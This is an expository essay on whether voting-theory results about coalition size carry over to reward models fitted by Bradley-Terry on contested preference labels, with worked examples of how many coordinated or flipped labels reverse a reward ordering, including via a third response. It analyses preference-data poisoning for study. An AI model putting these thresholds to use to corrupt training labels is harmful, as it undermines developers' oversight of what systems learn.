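# Do square-root coalition thresholds apply to reward models trained on contested comparisons?

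## How coalitions move elections and how reward models are fitted

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human judgements. People called labelers read two responses to the same request and record which one is better. A program fits a scoring function, called a reward model, to those records, and the developers then adjust the chatbot until its responses score well. On matters of politics, taste or tone, honest labelers may split almost evenly.

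Contested comparisons resemble close elections. In voting theory, it is well known that if voters split evenly and independently of one another, a group that votes as a bloc can often decide the outcome once its size reaches roughly the square root of the electorate. For a million voters, that is a thousand people. No published paper seems to prove or measure a square-root threshold for reward models when some of the labelers coordinate, so any answer has to draw on papers that mostly address other questions.

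### Votes, points and blocs

A coalition is a group of voters or labelers who coordinate their reports to change the result. Voting theorists call this manipulation, and they have known since the 1970s that no sensible voting rule prevents it. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that if a rule chooses among three or more options, allows any of them to win, and doesn't let a single voter dictate the outcome, then in some elections a voter can gain by voting untruthfully. The theorem doesn't establish how often such elections occur or how many people it takes to exploit them.

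Much of the work on coalition size concerns scoring rules. A scoring rule gives points for each position in a voter's ranking and elects the option with the most points. Plurality gives one point to the first choice and none to the rest. Veto gives one point to every option except the last. The Borda rule gives an option one point for each rival the voter ranks below it, so with m options the first choice gets m − 1 points and the last gets zero. An option's Borda score is its total divided by both the number of voters and the number of rivals, which is the average rate at which it beats the other options. Borda scores matter for reward models because a standard fit can put responses in the same order as their Borda scores if the dataset compares every pair of responses equally often (a balanced design).

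### The square root by arithmetic

The square root comes from basic probability. If 10,000 voters each choose between options A and B by tossing a fair coin, each vote contributes +1 or −1 to A's lead. Each contribution has a variance of 1, and the variances of independent contributions add up, so the lead has a variance of 10,000 and a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100. The winner is therefore usually ahead by no more than a couple of hundred votes.

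If a bloc adds k votes, all for A, then A wins unless the honest voters gave B a lead of more than k, ignoring ties. The normal curve gives the probability of such a lead, and the table shows the calculation for two electorates.

| Votes in the bloc | A's chance of winning, 10,000 honest voters | A's chance of winning, 1,000,000 honest voters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 54% | 50.4% |
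| 100 | 84% | 54% |
| 300 | 99.9% | 62% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 84% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 99.9% |

A coalition's chance of success depends on the ratio of its size, k, to the square root of the number of voters. If the electorate grows a hundredfold, the coalition must grow only tenfold to keep the same 84% chance, so the share of voters it needs falls from 1% to 0.1%. Here, a square-root threshold means a coalition size, proportional to the square root of the number of voters, at which success becomes likely.

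The square-root threshold applies only when each honest voter is almost equally likely to choose A or B. The margin is the amount by which the honest majority's share exceeds one half. If B has a margin of one percentage point, its expected lead is 200 votes among 10,000 voters and 20,000 among a million, while the standard deviation rises only from 100 to 1,000. To give A an even chance of winning, the bloc must match that expected lead, which is 2% of the electorate in both cases. A threshold that is a fixed share of the electorate is called linear. The change from a square-root to a linear threshold comes where the expected lead equals one standard deviation, at a margin of 1/(2√n) for n voters. That margin is half a percentage point for 10,000 voters and a twentieth of a point for a million, so a larger electorate must be more evenly balanced for the square-root threshold to apply.

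### The theorems and what they assume

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007), in *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, proved a version of this for scoring rules with any fixed number of options. They were after something else. Computer scientists had hoped that manipulation, though always possible somewhere, might be too hard to compute in practice, and the two authors wanted to know whether one could predict success from the size of the coalition alone. In their set-up a coalition joins a body of honest voters, knows exactly how those voters voted, and tries to make one chosen option win. (With two options the knowledge is worthless, since the bloc has only one sensible vote. With three or more it helps the bloc decide which rivals to starve of points.)

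Their first theorem shows that a coalition almost never has any power over the result if it grows more slowly than the square root of the number of honest voters. Its chance of having power shrinks in proportion to the ratio of its size to that square root. The conditions are mild: voters must vote independently but need not have the same probabilities, and each voter's choices must contain a minimum of randomness.

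Their second theorem covers coalitions that grow faster than the square root of the number of voters but remain a vanishing share of the electorate. It needs a stronger assumption, that every honest vote comes from the same distribution. If two or more options tie for the highest expected score, the coalition can almost always pick the winner from among them. If one option alone has the highest expected score, as in the one-point margin example, the coalition can almost never stop it from winning.

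An example of theirs makes the second case vivid. In a model that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, there is a correct ranking of the options, and q, a number between one half and one, sets how strongly each voter's ranking leans towards it. At q = 1/2 voters rank at random, every option has the same expected score, and a coalition somewhat above the square root can elect whichever it likes. Fix q at any value above one half, however slightly, and under the Borda rule the option at the top of the correct ranking becomes the sole favourite. In a large enough electorate the same coalition then achieves nothing. (The paper shows that the model meets the theorems' conditions; the contrast between the two values of q follows from that.)

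Xia and Conitzer (2008), in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*, extended the result from scoring rules to a much broader class. In this class, each vote generates a list of scores, the rule adds the lists, and the winner depends only on the order of the totals. They wrote that they knew of no commonly studied rule outside the class. For coalitions of order n^p with p below one half, they showed that the chance of changing the election result is at most a constant multiple of n^(p − 1/2), which goes to zero as n grows. For p between one half and one, according to Walsh's (2009) summary of their theorem in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, a simple greedy method succeeds under uniformly random votes with a probability that approaches one exponentially fast.

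Both papers left a gap at the square root itself, which Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2013), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, closed. They write the coalition's size as c√n and ask what happens as c rises from zero. Four assumptions do the work:

- The number of options stays fixed as the electorate grows.
- The rule treats all voters alike.
- Voters draw their rankings independently from one distribution, in which every ranking has some minimum probability.
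- Every option keeps at least some fixed chance of winning, however large the electorate.

The last assumption introduces the even balance. The authors exclude options whose chance of winning approaches zero as the electorate grows, because such options would need a coalition that is a fixed share of the voters.

Under these assumptions, a coalition with a large enough c can elect any option with probability as close to one as desired. For generalized scoring rules, they add that the probability that any coalition of size c√n can change the result is at most a constant times c. For every c in between, this probability lies strictly between zero and one and rises smoothly, so the "threshold" marks a scale rather than an abrupt change. Walsh's simulations had already suggested this for the veto rule with three options. Across electorates of different sizes, the coalition's chance of success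 followed a single curve, about 1 − (2/3)e^(−c), which gives one third with no coalition, about 75% with √n members and about 97% with 3√n.

The general theorem shows how the required coalition grows with the electorate, but its constants are of little use for estimating the coalition's size. For two options chosen by fair coin, the formula that Mossel and colleagues give for a 90% guarantee puts c at about 91, or more than 9,000 people in an electorate of 10,000. A direct calculation with the normal curve shows that about 165 people are enough to elect either option 90% of the time.

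The proof represents the shares of voters who hold each possible ranking as a point in space. Mossel and colleagues show that a voting rule is a generalized scoring rule exactly when it divides this space with a finite number of hyperplanes (flat boundaries) and assigns one winner to each region and each piece of boundary. Chance scatters the point around its expected position by a distance of order 1/√n, and a coalition of k voters can shift it by at most 2k/n. If the expected position lies on a boundary between two winners, k has to be of order √n for the shift to be comparable to the scatter. If it lies a fixed distance inside a region, k has to be of order n for the shift to reach a boundary. Almost every familiar rule has this structure, including instant-runoff voting and Copeland's method, but Mossel and colleagues found an exception in Dodgson's rule.

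Without such structure, the square-root threshold can fail altogether. In the paper's counterexample, the options are numbered from 1 to m, and the winner is the option that corresponds to the remainder when the sum of all voters' first choices is divided by m. This rule treats all voters alike, yet any single voter can always elect any option. The rule is unrealistic, but it matters for the comparison with reward models because it shows that the threshold depends on how the procedure turns votes into a result as well as on how people vote.

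Independence matters as much as balance. Suppose a common influence tilts all 10,000 coins together, so that each lands on A with the same probability, anywhere from 45% to 55%. The lead can then reach about a thousand votes either way, and a bloc of 100 raises A's chance of winning from 50% to only 55%, compared with 84% when the coins were independent. In an electorate of a million, a 1% bloc still adds the same five points. When shared influences are that large, a bloc's power depends on its share of the vote rather than on how its size compares with the square root of the electorate. Labelers who work from the same written instructions might well lean together in this way.

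### Blocs fixed in advance and blocs chosen afterwards

The phrase "a coalition can change the result" also has two meanings. In the fair-coin example, the bloc exists before anyone votes. The coalition can also be identified after the votes are in, as the smallest set of voters whose changed votes would reverse the outcome. Mossel and colleagues treat these as separate quantities. The first belongs to the study of coalitional manipulation. The second is the margin of victory, or the bribery problem if the changed votes must elect one particular option. Pritchard and Wilson (2009) likewise studied how many voters somebody would have to recruit to form a successful coalition when votes are uniformly random.

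Swinging an election takes fewer votes when they can be chosen after the count, because every changed vote can come from the other side. Moving a vote from B to A shifts the lead by two, whereas adding a vote shifts it by one. In the 10,000-voter election, adding 100 votes for A gives it an 84% chance of winning, while switching 100 of B's votes to A after the count gives it about 98%. In both cases, the number of votes needed for a given chance of winning grows with the square root of the electorate, and only the multiple differs. For preference data, the first case corresponds to a group of labelers who agree on how to label before they see their assignments, and the second to somebody who can alter the records of a finished dataset. Flipping a label from one response to the other shifts the lead by two, and adding or dropping a label shifts it by one.

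### From labels to a reward

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a three-step pipeline. Developers first train a language model that can follow requests. They then collect human preference data and train a reward model on it. Finally, they optimise the language model by sampling its responses, scoring them with the reward model and reinforcing those that score well. Modern training adds other stages, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

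The data consists of comparisons, each with a prompt and two responses. A label is one labeler's recorded choice between the responses. To illustrate style, Lambert gives two replies to a person panicking about a presentation the next day. One is brisk and tells the person to practise, sleep and stop overthinking; the other opens with sympathy and suggests a single practice run. A labeler would pick one, and the dataset would store the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply. Some projects also ask how strong the preference is, but the most common practice is to reduce the answer to a plain choice. Honest people could easily split evenly over these two replies, which would make this a contested comparison, or near tie. In a consensus comparison, a large majority of honest labelers agree, as they presumably would if one reply were rude and wrong.

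To get from choices to numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a reward r and sets the probability that a labeler picks response A over response B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

The formula depends only on the reward gap, r_A − r_B, so adding the same constant to every reward does not affect the result. A gap of 0 corresponds to an even split, a gap of 1 to 73% for A, a gap of 2 to 88% and a gap of 3 to 95%. The sign of the gap shows which response ranks higher. Lambert calls the assumption a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well.

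Training fits the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means it finds the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable. It does this by minimising the average of −log P over all labels, where P is the probability the model gives to the labeler's choice. A label contributes 0.13 to the sum if the chosen response's reward is 2 higher than the other's, 0.69 if the two rewards are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen response's reward is 2 lower. Each label pushes the gap between the rewards towards its chosen response with a force equal to 1 − P, and the fit settles where these pushes cancel.

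The simplest case is a single comparison with many labels and two rewards that can take any value. The pushes then cancel when the model's probability for A equals the share s of labelers who chose A, so the reward gap is ln(s/(1 − s)). With 5,050 labels for A and 4,950 for B, the gap is 0.02. Adding 200 labels for B changes it to −0.02. In this isolated case, the majority vote determines the sign of the gap.

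Real reward models use one set of parameters to compute the reward for every response, including responses no labeler saw, instead of fitting a separate number to each. The usual design replaces a language model's output layer with a small layer that turns the model's internal summary of the prompt and response into a single number, then trains the whole model on the labels. Because the parameters are shared, a label on one comparison can shift the rewards in another. Training also usually stops before the likelihood reaches its maximum. According to Lambert, the most common practice is a single pass over the data, to avoid overfitting.

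Developers then use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, the language model produces several responses to a prompt and the developers keep the one with the highest reward. Only the order of the rewards matters, so a gap of 0.02 has the same effect as a gap of 2. In reinforcement learning, developers use the reward for each completed response to update the language model, so the size of the gap matters too. They limit these updates because the reward is at best a proxy for what they want, and optimising it too hard makes the results worse.

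### What would count as the winner, and what as the electorate

An election has one winner and one electorate, but for a reward model we have to choose what counts as each. The closest match to a winner is the sign of the reward gap on a contested comparison, since it takes one of two values and changes when the gap passes through zero. We could equally choose the top-scoring response in best-of-N sampling, or the chatbot's behavior after reinforcement learning, though a tiny change in a tiny gap may hardly affect that behavior.

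The choice of n matters even more to the arithmetic. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 labels, ten on each of 10,000 comparisons. If the electorate for a contested comparison is its own ten labels, the square root is about 3, nearly a third of them. If the electorate is the whole dataset, the square root is about 316, or 0.3% of the labels. If the reward model scores similar prompts by the same features, the electorate might be a group of related comparisons, whose size can't be read directly from the dataset. Applying the threshold to a reward model requires deciding which quantity corresponds to the winner and which to n.

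## The case that the square-root threshold carries over

The coalition theorems apply directly to reward models when fitting one amounts to running a scoring rule. This happens if each response has its own reward, which can take any value, and the comparison design is balanced. The Bradley-Terry fit then ranks the responses by their Borda scores. Labels add up to a result much as votes do, and a coalition of roughly the square root of the number of labels can reverse a close result. Real datasets are rarely balanced, so the fit is usually not strictly a scoring rule, but near a tie it is close enough to one that the square-root threshold still holds.

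### The fit depends only on win totals

Suppose a prompt has m responses. Let w_ij be the number of labels for response i over response j, and n_ij the total number of labels comparing the two. Response i's total wins, W_i, are the sum of w_ij over all other responses j.

Another way to write the Bradley-Terry probability that i beats j is exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)). Its logarithm is r_i − log(exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)). A label for i therefore adds r_i to the log-likelihood, a label for j adds r_j, and both subtract the same second term. Over the whole dataset this gives

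log-likelihood = Σ_i W_i r_i − Σ_{i<j} n_ij log(exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)).

The individual labels have dropped out. Once the numbers n_ij are settled, the rewards depend on nothing but each response's total wins. At the maximum the derivative with respect to each r_i is zero, which yields the win-total equation:

W_i = Σ_j n_ij × P(i over j).

The fitted rewards make each response's expected number of wins equal its actual number. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, call this the "retrodictive criterion" and illustrate it with sport, where it would be odd to claim, from the results alone, that a team should have expected to win more games than it did.

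Suppose three labels form a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. Reversing all three leaves every total unchanged, so by the equation it leaves every reward unchanged too.

### From win totals to Borda scores

In a balanced design every n_ij equals the same number N, and dividing the win-total equation by N gives W_i/N = Σ_j P(i over j), where j runs over i's rivals. Now add one half to both sides, as if i also met itself and won half the time. The right-hand side becomes F(r_i), where

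F(x) = Σ_j 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − r_j)))

and the sum runs over all m responses, including i. This is one function, the same for every response, and it rises strictly with x. So one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has more wins. Since i's Borda score is W_i divided by N(m − 1), ordering by reward and ordering by Borda score are the same thing.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this equivalence in *Distributional Preference Learning* for unlimited data with pairs drawn uniformly at random. They were studying hidden context, their term for anything that influences a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the labeler was. Their proof is by contradiction rather than through F, and it also covers fits that penalise large rewards. It doesn't assume that labelers choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, which matters for contested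 comparisons because the labels may come from two camps with firm, opposite opinions.

Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) showed in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* that a version of the Borda count and the Bradley-Terry fit both converge to an optimal ranking under the same noise condition, which is weaker than assuming the Bradley-Terry model. They called the Bradley-Terry result the more surprising. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) proved the equivalence again in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* for finite, equal numbers of labels, and warned that it may fail when the numbers differ.

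Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested this in a small synthetic experiment. The options were numbers between 0 and 1. Everybody valued an option below 0.8 at its own number, while options from 0.8 upwards were worth twice their number to half the people and nothing to the rest. The learned rewards tracked the Borda scores closely and diverged from the average values. For example, an option at 0.9 is worth 0.9 on average but wins only about half its comparisons, so the fitted model ranks it below an option that everybody values at 0.5, which wins about 60%.

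### What a third response makes possible

On a single pair of responses, as in an election with two options, people gain nothing by lying, because choosing the response they prefer already helps it most.

Labelers can also influence whether A ranks above B through comparisons with a third response, C. A label on the A-C comparison adds a win to A or to C, and A's total wins affect whether it ranks above B. A labeler who prefers B to A and A to C can therefore help B by choosing C over A. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive comes from the Borda rule.

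Suppose each of the three pairs has 10,000 labels. A beats B by 5,100 to 4,900, and A and B each beat C by 6,000 to 4,000. The table shows the effect of flipping 201 labels on the A-C comparison from A to C.

| | Honest labels | After 201 flips |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for A over B | 5,100 | 5,100 |
| Labels for A over C | 6,000 | 5,799 |
| Labels for B over C | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| A's total wins | 11,100 | 10,899 |
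| B's total wins | 10,900 | 10,900 |
| C's total wins | 8,000 | 8,201 |
| Reward gap, r_A − r_B | 0.027 | −0.0001 |

B now has the higher reward, although A still wins the direct comparison by 5,100 to 4,900. The flipped labels are two thirds of one percent of the total. Including C had already narrowed the reward gap between A and B before any labels were flipped. With only the A-B labels, the gap would have been ln(5,100/4,900) = 0.040.

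The threshold of 201 follows a square-root pattern if it is close to the sampling error of A's lead, W_A − W_B, which grows with the square root of the number of labels. Each A-B label changes the lead by +1 or −1, so the 10,000 A-B labels contribute a variance of 4 × 10,000 × 0.51 × 0.49 = 9,996. Each of the other two comparisons contributes 10,000 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 2,400. The total variance is 14,796, which gives a sampling error of about 122. A's lead of 200 among honest labels is therefore about 1.6 sampling errors. If these shares were the labelers' true probabilities, a fresh set of honest labels would put B ahead of A about one time in twenty.

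So the coalition is about as large as the sampling error, as expected at a square-root threshold. This holds only because the lead is small. With a million labels per pair and the same shares, the lead would be 20,000, the sampling error would be about 1,216, and the coalition would need 20,001 flips. As in elections, the threshold grows linearly with the number of labels when the percentage lead is fixed.

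The relevant lead is now a difference between Borda scores, which can be quite unlike the split on the direct comparison. In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, A gets 60% of the labels against B and 60% against C, while B gets 90% against C. With 10,000 labels per pair, A wins 12,000 comparisons and B wins 13,000, so B receives the higher reward even though a clear majority prefers A to B.

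*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) restates the theorem and uses such reversals to argue against the standard method. In its example, five people rank colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue; three rank blue first, then red, then green. Between red and blue alone, blue wins by three to two. When green is added, red has 7 pairwise wins, blue 6 and green 2, so a colour that nobody ranks first has reversed the order of the other two. People also have an incentive to misreport their rankings. If two of the three who prefer blue claimed to like green better than red, red would drop to 5 wins and blue would come first.

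### How many labels make up the electorate

In this simple setting, the sampling error also determines which number goes under the square root. The calculation is elementary and does not come from any of these papers. If every comparison is close to an even split, the A-B labels contribute a variance of N to A's lead over B, and each of the 2(m − 2) comparisons between A or B and another response contributes N/4. The total variance is mN/2, which equals T/(m − 1), where T is the number of labels on the whole prompt. The sampling error of the lead is therefore √(T/(m − 1)).

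For two responses, the sampling error is √T, the familiar result from elections. It falls when the same number of labels covers more responses. With 30,000 labels on one prompt, it is 173 wins for two responses, 122 for three and 58 for ten. Asking labelers about more responses without collecting more labels therefore makes any given pair of tied responses easier to reverse.

Some datasets have this much data per item, but the items are usually whole chatbots. On public leaderboards called AI arenas, visitors compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots, and the operators rank the chatbots with a Bradley-Terry fit. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites an arena with 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons. If the arena's design were balanced and the chatbots evenly matched, the sampling error of one chatbot's lead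 over another would be √(1,700,000/129), or about 115 wins.

Neighbours on such leaderboards seem to be that close. Hays and colleagues report that the top chatbot on one arena won only 58% of its comparisons with the chatbot in twentieth place. If that gap is spread evenly over the 19 places, neighbours are about 0.017 apart in reward. Sun and colleagues' figures imply that the sampling error of the gap between two chatbots is also about 0.017, though the match is only rough because the two papers describe different dates. A typical pair of neighbours would then be about where the threshold changes from square-root to linear.

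There is also direct evidence that chance decides many of these places. Hays and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers submitted two identical copies of a chatbot to an arena, and one ranked several places above the other. In their own simulations, submitting one extra copy improved some chatbots' best rank by as much as eight places on average. That was on specialised leaderboards that averaged fewer than 30 votes per pair; the gain was much smaller on the general text leaderboard, which had more votes per pair. These experiments don't test the threshold itself, because none of the votes came from a coalition. They do establish its precondition, that sampling error is often as large as the differences between chatbots.

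### Unequal counts bend the boundary

The proof relied heavily on balance. Without it, the rewards still depend only on win totals, but the response with more wins need not have the higher reward, since it may have been in more comparisons or met weaker rivals. To see whether the election theorems still apply, we have to look at the boundary between "A above B" and "B above A" in the space of possible win totals. From here, we derive the square root from the win-total equation and published results on sampling error, rather than from a published theorem.

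With three responses the boundary is flat. On it A and B have equal rewards, so they share the same predicted probability p of beating C. The win-total equation then reads W_A = n_AB/2 + n_AC p for A and W_B = n_AB/2 + n_BC p for B. Eliminating p shows that A ranks above B exactly when

(W_A − n_AB/2) / n_AC > (W_B − n_AB/2) / n_BC.

This is still a comparison of two weighted totals, but labels on a thinly covered comparison can carry ten times the weight of labels on a well-covered one. If the B-C comparison in the earlier example has only 1,000 labels, of which B wins 600, the left side is 0.61 and the right side is 0.50, so A is ahead. Putting B ahead then takes either 1,101 flips on the A-C comparison or only 111 flips from C to B on the B-C comparison. In the balanced version, either route took 201 flips.

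A fourth response, D, bends the boundary. Let q be the probability with which A and B, still level with each other, beat D. Both of their totals are linear in p and q, as before. But C and D also meet each other, and the probability that C beats D follows from p and q as

(1 − p)q / ((1 − p)q + p(1 − q)),

which is not linear in either. As p and q vary, the win totals trace out a curved surface. It flattens only in special cases, for instance when nobody compares C with D, or when A and B meet C and D in the same proportions.

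A generalized scoring rule needs flat boundaries that don't change with the votes, so an unbalanced Bradley-Terry fit over four or more responses generally isn't one. Even without flat boundaries, half of the theorem of Mossel and colleagues still holds, namely that a coalition whose size is a large enough multiple of √n can decide a balanced election. The theorem's guarantee that much smaller coalitions are powerless no longer applies. Their rule about remainders, under which a single voter can always elect anybody, shows that this guarantee can fail when the boundaries are irregular enough.

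### A smooth boundary is enough

The Bradley-Terry boundary is smooth, so it is nearly flat over short distances. Sampling error moves the shares of wins by an amount of order 1/√n. Over that distance, the boundary departs from a flat surface by only order 1/n, which becomes negligible as n grows. The threshold therefore depends on how far chance moves the reward gap compared with how far k flips can move it.

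Statisticians have worked out the chance part in detail. For a fixed number of responses, the fitted rewards become normally distributed around their long-run values as labels accumulate. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) derives their distribution for comparison counts that may differ from pair to pair. Proofs are harder when the number of responses also grows. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) describes proofs for general designs as significantly more challenging than those for regular ones. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, give a proof for any fixed design that meets a condition on how well the comparisons connect the responses.

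Their variance formula can be read as describing an electrical network, in which each response is a junction and each comparison is a wire between two junctions. The wire between i and j conducts in proportion to n_ij P(1 − P), where n_ij is the number of labels and P is the probability that i beats j, so it conducts best with many labels and an even split. The effective resistance R between A and B is the resistance of the whole network measured between those two junctions. Han and colleagues prove that the error in the fitted gap, divided by √R, approaches a standard normal distribution. If every comparison gets four times as many labels, R falls to a quarter and the sampling error halves.

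To first order, in the same network, one flip on the A-B comparison moves the gap by R. A flip on any other comparison moves it by at most R, because when a current runs from A to B, no two junctions differ more in voltage than A and B. Han and colleagues use this fact, the maximum principle, for another purpose, but applying it to flips takes little extra argument.

Flipping k labels moves the gap by at most kR, while chance moves it by about √R. These amounts are equal when k = 1/√R, which grows as √n because R shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A coalition that can flip far fewer labels than this can change the order only if the honest gap is within kR of zero. For tied responses, the probability of that is about 0.8k√R, which is small enough to supply the missing guarantee.

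The formula agrees with the direct count in the balanced example. The A-B wire there conducts 2,499 and the route through C another 1,200, so R is 1/3,699 and the sampling error of the gap is about 0.016. The formula gives 61 flips on the A-B comparison. Each flip shifts the lead by two wins, so together they shift it by 122, which is the sampling error found by the direct count.

Han and colleagues also show that in large, well-connected designs where no pair meets more than once, the effective resistance R depends almost entirely on d_A and d_B, the numbers of labels that include A and B. If all the splits are nearly even, R is about 4(1/d_A + 1/d_B). In an unbalanced dataset, the n to use is therefore the number of labels that involve the two responses, and the smaller count dominates. If A and B each appear in 26,000 labels, a coalition needs about 114 flips of A's labels to match the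 sampling error. If B appears in only 400, it needs about 10 flips of B's labels, however much data there is on A.

The derivation assumes that honest labels are independent, as in elections. It also requires the honest gap to be no larger than a few times √R; if the gap is larger, the coalition again needs a fixed share. No response may win or lose so consistently that its reward diverges, and the numbers of labels on the various comparisons must grow roughly in step. The exact variance formula also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the labelers correctly. If it doesn't, the constant changes but the rate does not, because the variance of a sum of independent labels is still proportional to their number. Very unbalanced designs are a more serious concern. Han and colleagues note earlier simulations in which the normal approximation failed under severe imbalance, even though the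 comparisons were highly connected.

### Other ways of fitting the rewards

A coalition might face a method other than a Bradley-Terry reward model, and the link with Borda depends on the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. The results below for particular losses are derived here unless a source is named, and all of them assume that rewards can take any value.

Squared error keeps the link and even strengthens it. Suppose each label has a target of +1 if it chooses i over j and −1 if it chooses j, and the fit minimises the squared difference between the target and r_i − r_j. In a balanced design, with rewards that sum to zero, the solution is

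r_i = (2W_i/N − (m − 1)) / m,

a straight-line function of total wins. In an unbalanced design the equations remain linear, so every boundary stays flat and the method is a generalized scoring rule without qualification. Squaring the error in the predicted probability is another matter, since labels then count for more on some comparisons than on others and total wins no longer settle the order.

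Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the labels. It uses the Bradley-Terry likelihood but replaces r with an implied reward, which is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability for a response and the starting model's. If training can reach any set of probabilities, the differences between implied rewards can take any values. The win-total equation then holds, and with a balanced design the implied rewards follow the Borda order. The trained model's probabilities may follow a different order, because a response that started out very unlikely can become many times more likely and still be unlikely.

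Win totals are not always enough to fit the probit model, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve. Hamilton and colleagues explain why, following a result from 1963. Reversing a circle of three labels, as above, leaves the win totals unchanged. The likelihood is also unchanged for every such circle only if the odds around each circle multiply to one, and this forces the Bradley-Terry formula. Among models in which labels are independent and depend only on the strengths of the two items, Bradley-Terry is therefore the only one that can be fitted from win totals alone. The probit fit gives more weight to labels on lopsided comparisons.

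The choice between a Bradley-Terry and a probit fit can change the order. Suppose each pair has 10,000 labels, and A beats C by 9,500 to 500, B beats C by 7,500 to 2,500, and B beats A by 6,100 to 3,900. The Bradley-Terry fit puts B first because B has 13,600 wins to A's 13,400. The probit fit puts A first because it gives more weight to A's lopsided win over C. Hamilton and colleagues add that the two models usually give very similar fits in practice, and Sun and colleagues describe the logistic curve as partly a mathematical convenience. But a coalition at the square-root threshold works on small leads, where a slight difference between fits can decide the order.

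Only the first step of the Borda proof fails for probit, because the sums of predicted win probabilities don't match the observed wins. The second step still holds. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) points out that rewards and summed predicted win probabilities come in the same order for any strictly increasing curve. The paper's own method learns the curve from the data and may leave it flat in places, so the second step can fail too. It therefore recommends ranking by the summed probabilities instead of the rewards.

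| Loss | Order of rewards in a balanced design | Boundary when label counts differ |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry likelihood | Borda | Flat for three responses, generally curved for more |
| DPO likelihood | Borda, for implied rewards | As for Bradley-Terry |
| Squared error on the reward gap | Borda | Flat |
| Probit likelihood | Often Borda, with exceptions | Generally curved |

These differences matter little for the threshold itself. The probit fit is as smooth as the Bradley-Terry fit, so the same argument implies a square-root threshold near its own boundary. The choice of loss mainly affects which pairs count as nearly tied and how much a given flip moves the fit.

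### Most reward data is too sparse for this

The small number of labels per response is a larger obstacle. Sun and colleagues observe that in typical reward-modelling data each response is compared only once, so N responses have only N/2 comparisons. If A had its own reward and a single label in its favour, its win-total equation would be 1 = P(A over B), which no finite reward gap satisfies. The fit would push the gap towards infinity, and flipping the label would push it towards infinity in the other direction. That one label would decide the result, because no comparison links A or B to responses on other prompts.

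The case for the square-root threshold is strongest when many people label several responses to the same prompt, or when the items being compared are whole chatbots. Most real reward models avoid the problem of having only one label per comparison because they share features across comparisons, but this sharing also changes which labelers count as the electorate.

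## The case that a fixed share of the labels is needed

The square-root threshold depends on the honest labels being tied or nearly tied. One can accept the theorems behind it and still doubt that real comparisons are often that close. When a comparison isn't close, a coalition has to be large enough to cancel the honest majority's lead, which is a fixed share of the labels. No paper seems to make this argument about reward models, so it has to be assembled from arithmetic, voting theory and datasets in which several people labeled the same comparison.

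### What a margin costs a coalition

Suppose a share 1/2 + d of honest labelers choose B over A, where d is the margin. B's expected lead among n honest labels is then 2dn. A coalition that adds labels for A must match that lead to have an even chance of putting A ahead.

| Honest split | Expected lead, 10,000 labels | Expected lead, 1,000,000 labels | Lead as a share of honest labels |
|---|---|---|---|
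| 51–49 | 200 | 20,000 | 2% |
| 55–45 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 70–30 | 4,000 | 400,000 | 40% |
| For comparison: √n | 100 | 1,000 | 1% and 0.1% |

If the coalition flips labels instead of adding them, half as many are enough.

With an expected 51–49 split against A and 10,000 labels, a coalition of 100 raises A's chance of coming out ahead from about 2% to 16%. With a million labels and the same split, a coalition of 1,000 faces an expected lead of 20 standard deviations, so its chance of success is around 10^−80.

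The square root still appears in the calculation, but it now determines only how sharp the threshold is. With a million honest labels split 55–45, the threshold is a coalition of 100,000, a tenth of the honest labels. A coalition of 98,000 has about a 2% chance of success, and one of 102,000 has about a 98% chance.

As in elections, the threshold changes from square-root to linear at a margin of d = 1/(2√n), where n is the number of labels and d is the majority's share minus one half. For 10,000 labels, that margin is half a percentage point. In a reward model that fits this comparison alone, the reward gap near a tie is about 4d, so the change comes at a gap of 0.02 for 10,000 labels and 0.002 for a million. For a given margin, the threshold becomes linear at 1/(4d²) labels, which is 2,500 for a 51–49 split, 100 for a 55–45 split and about six for a 70–30 split.

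*Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on training automated raters to predict how people's preferences divide, gives the variance of a share estimated from m labels as p(1 − p)/m, where p is the true share. Near an even split, the standard error is therefore about 1/(2√m), which equals the crossover margin. So the square-root threshold applies to a comparison only if that comparison's labels cannot reliably show which response most people prefer.

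If every honest share between 0 and 100% were equally likely, a fraction 1/√n of comparisons would fall within the crossover margin, or one in a hundred at 10,000 labels and one in a thousand at a million. Real shares won't be spread that evenly, but near ties would be common only if the shares were concentrated very tightly around one half.

### When the threshold is linear

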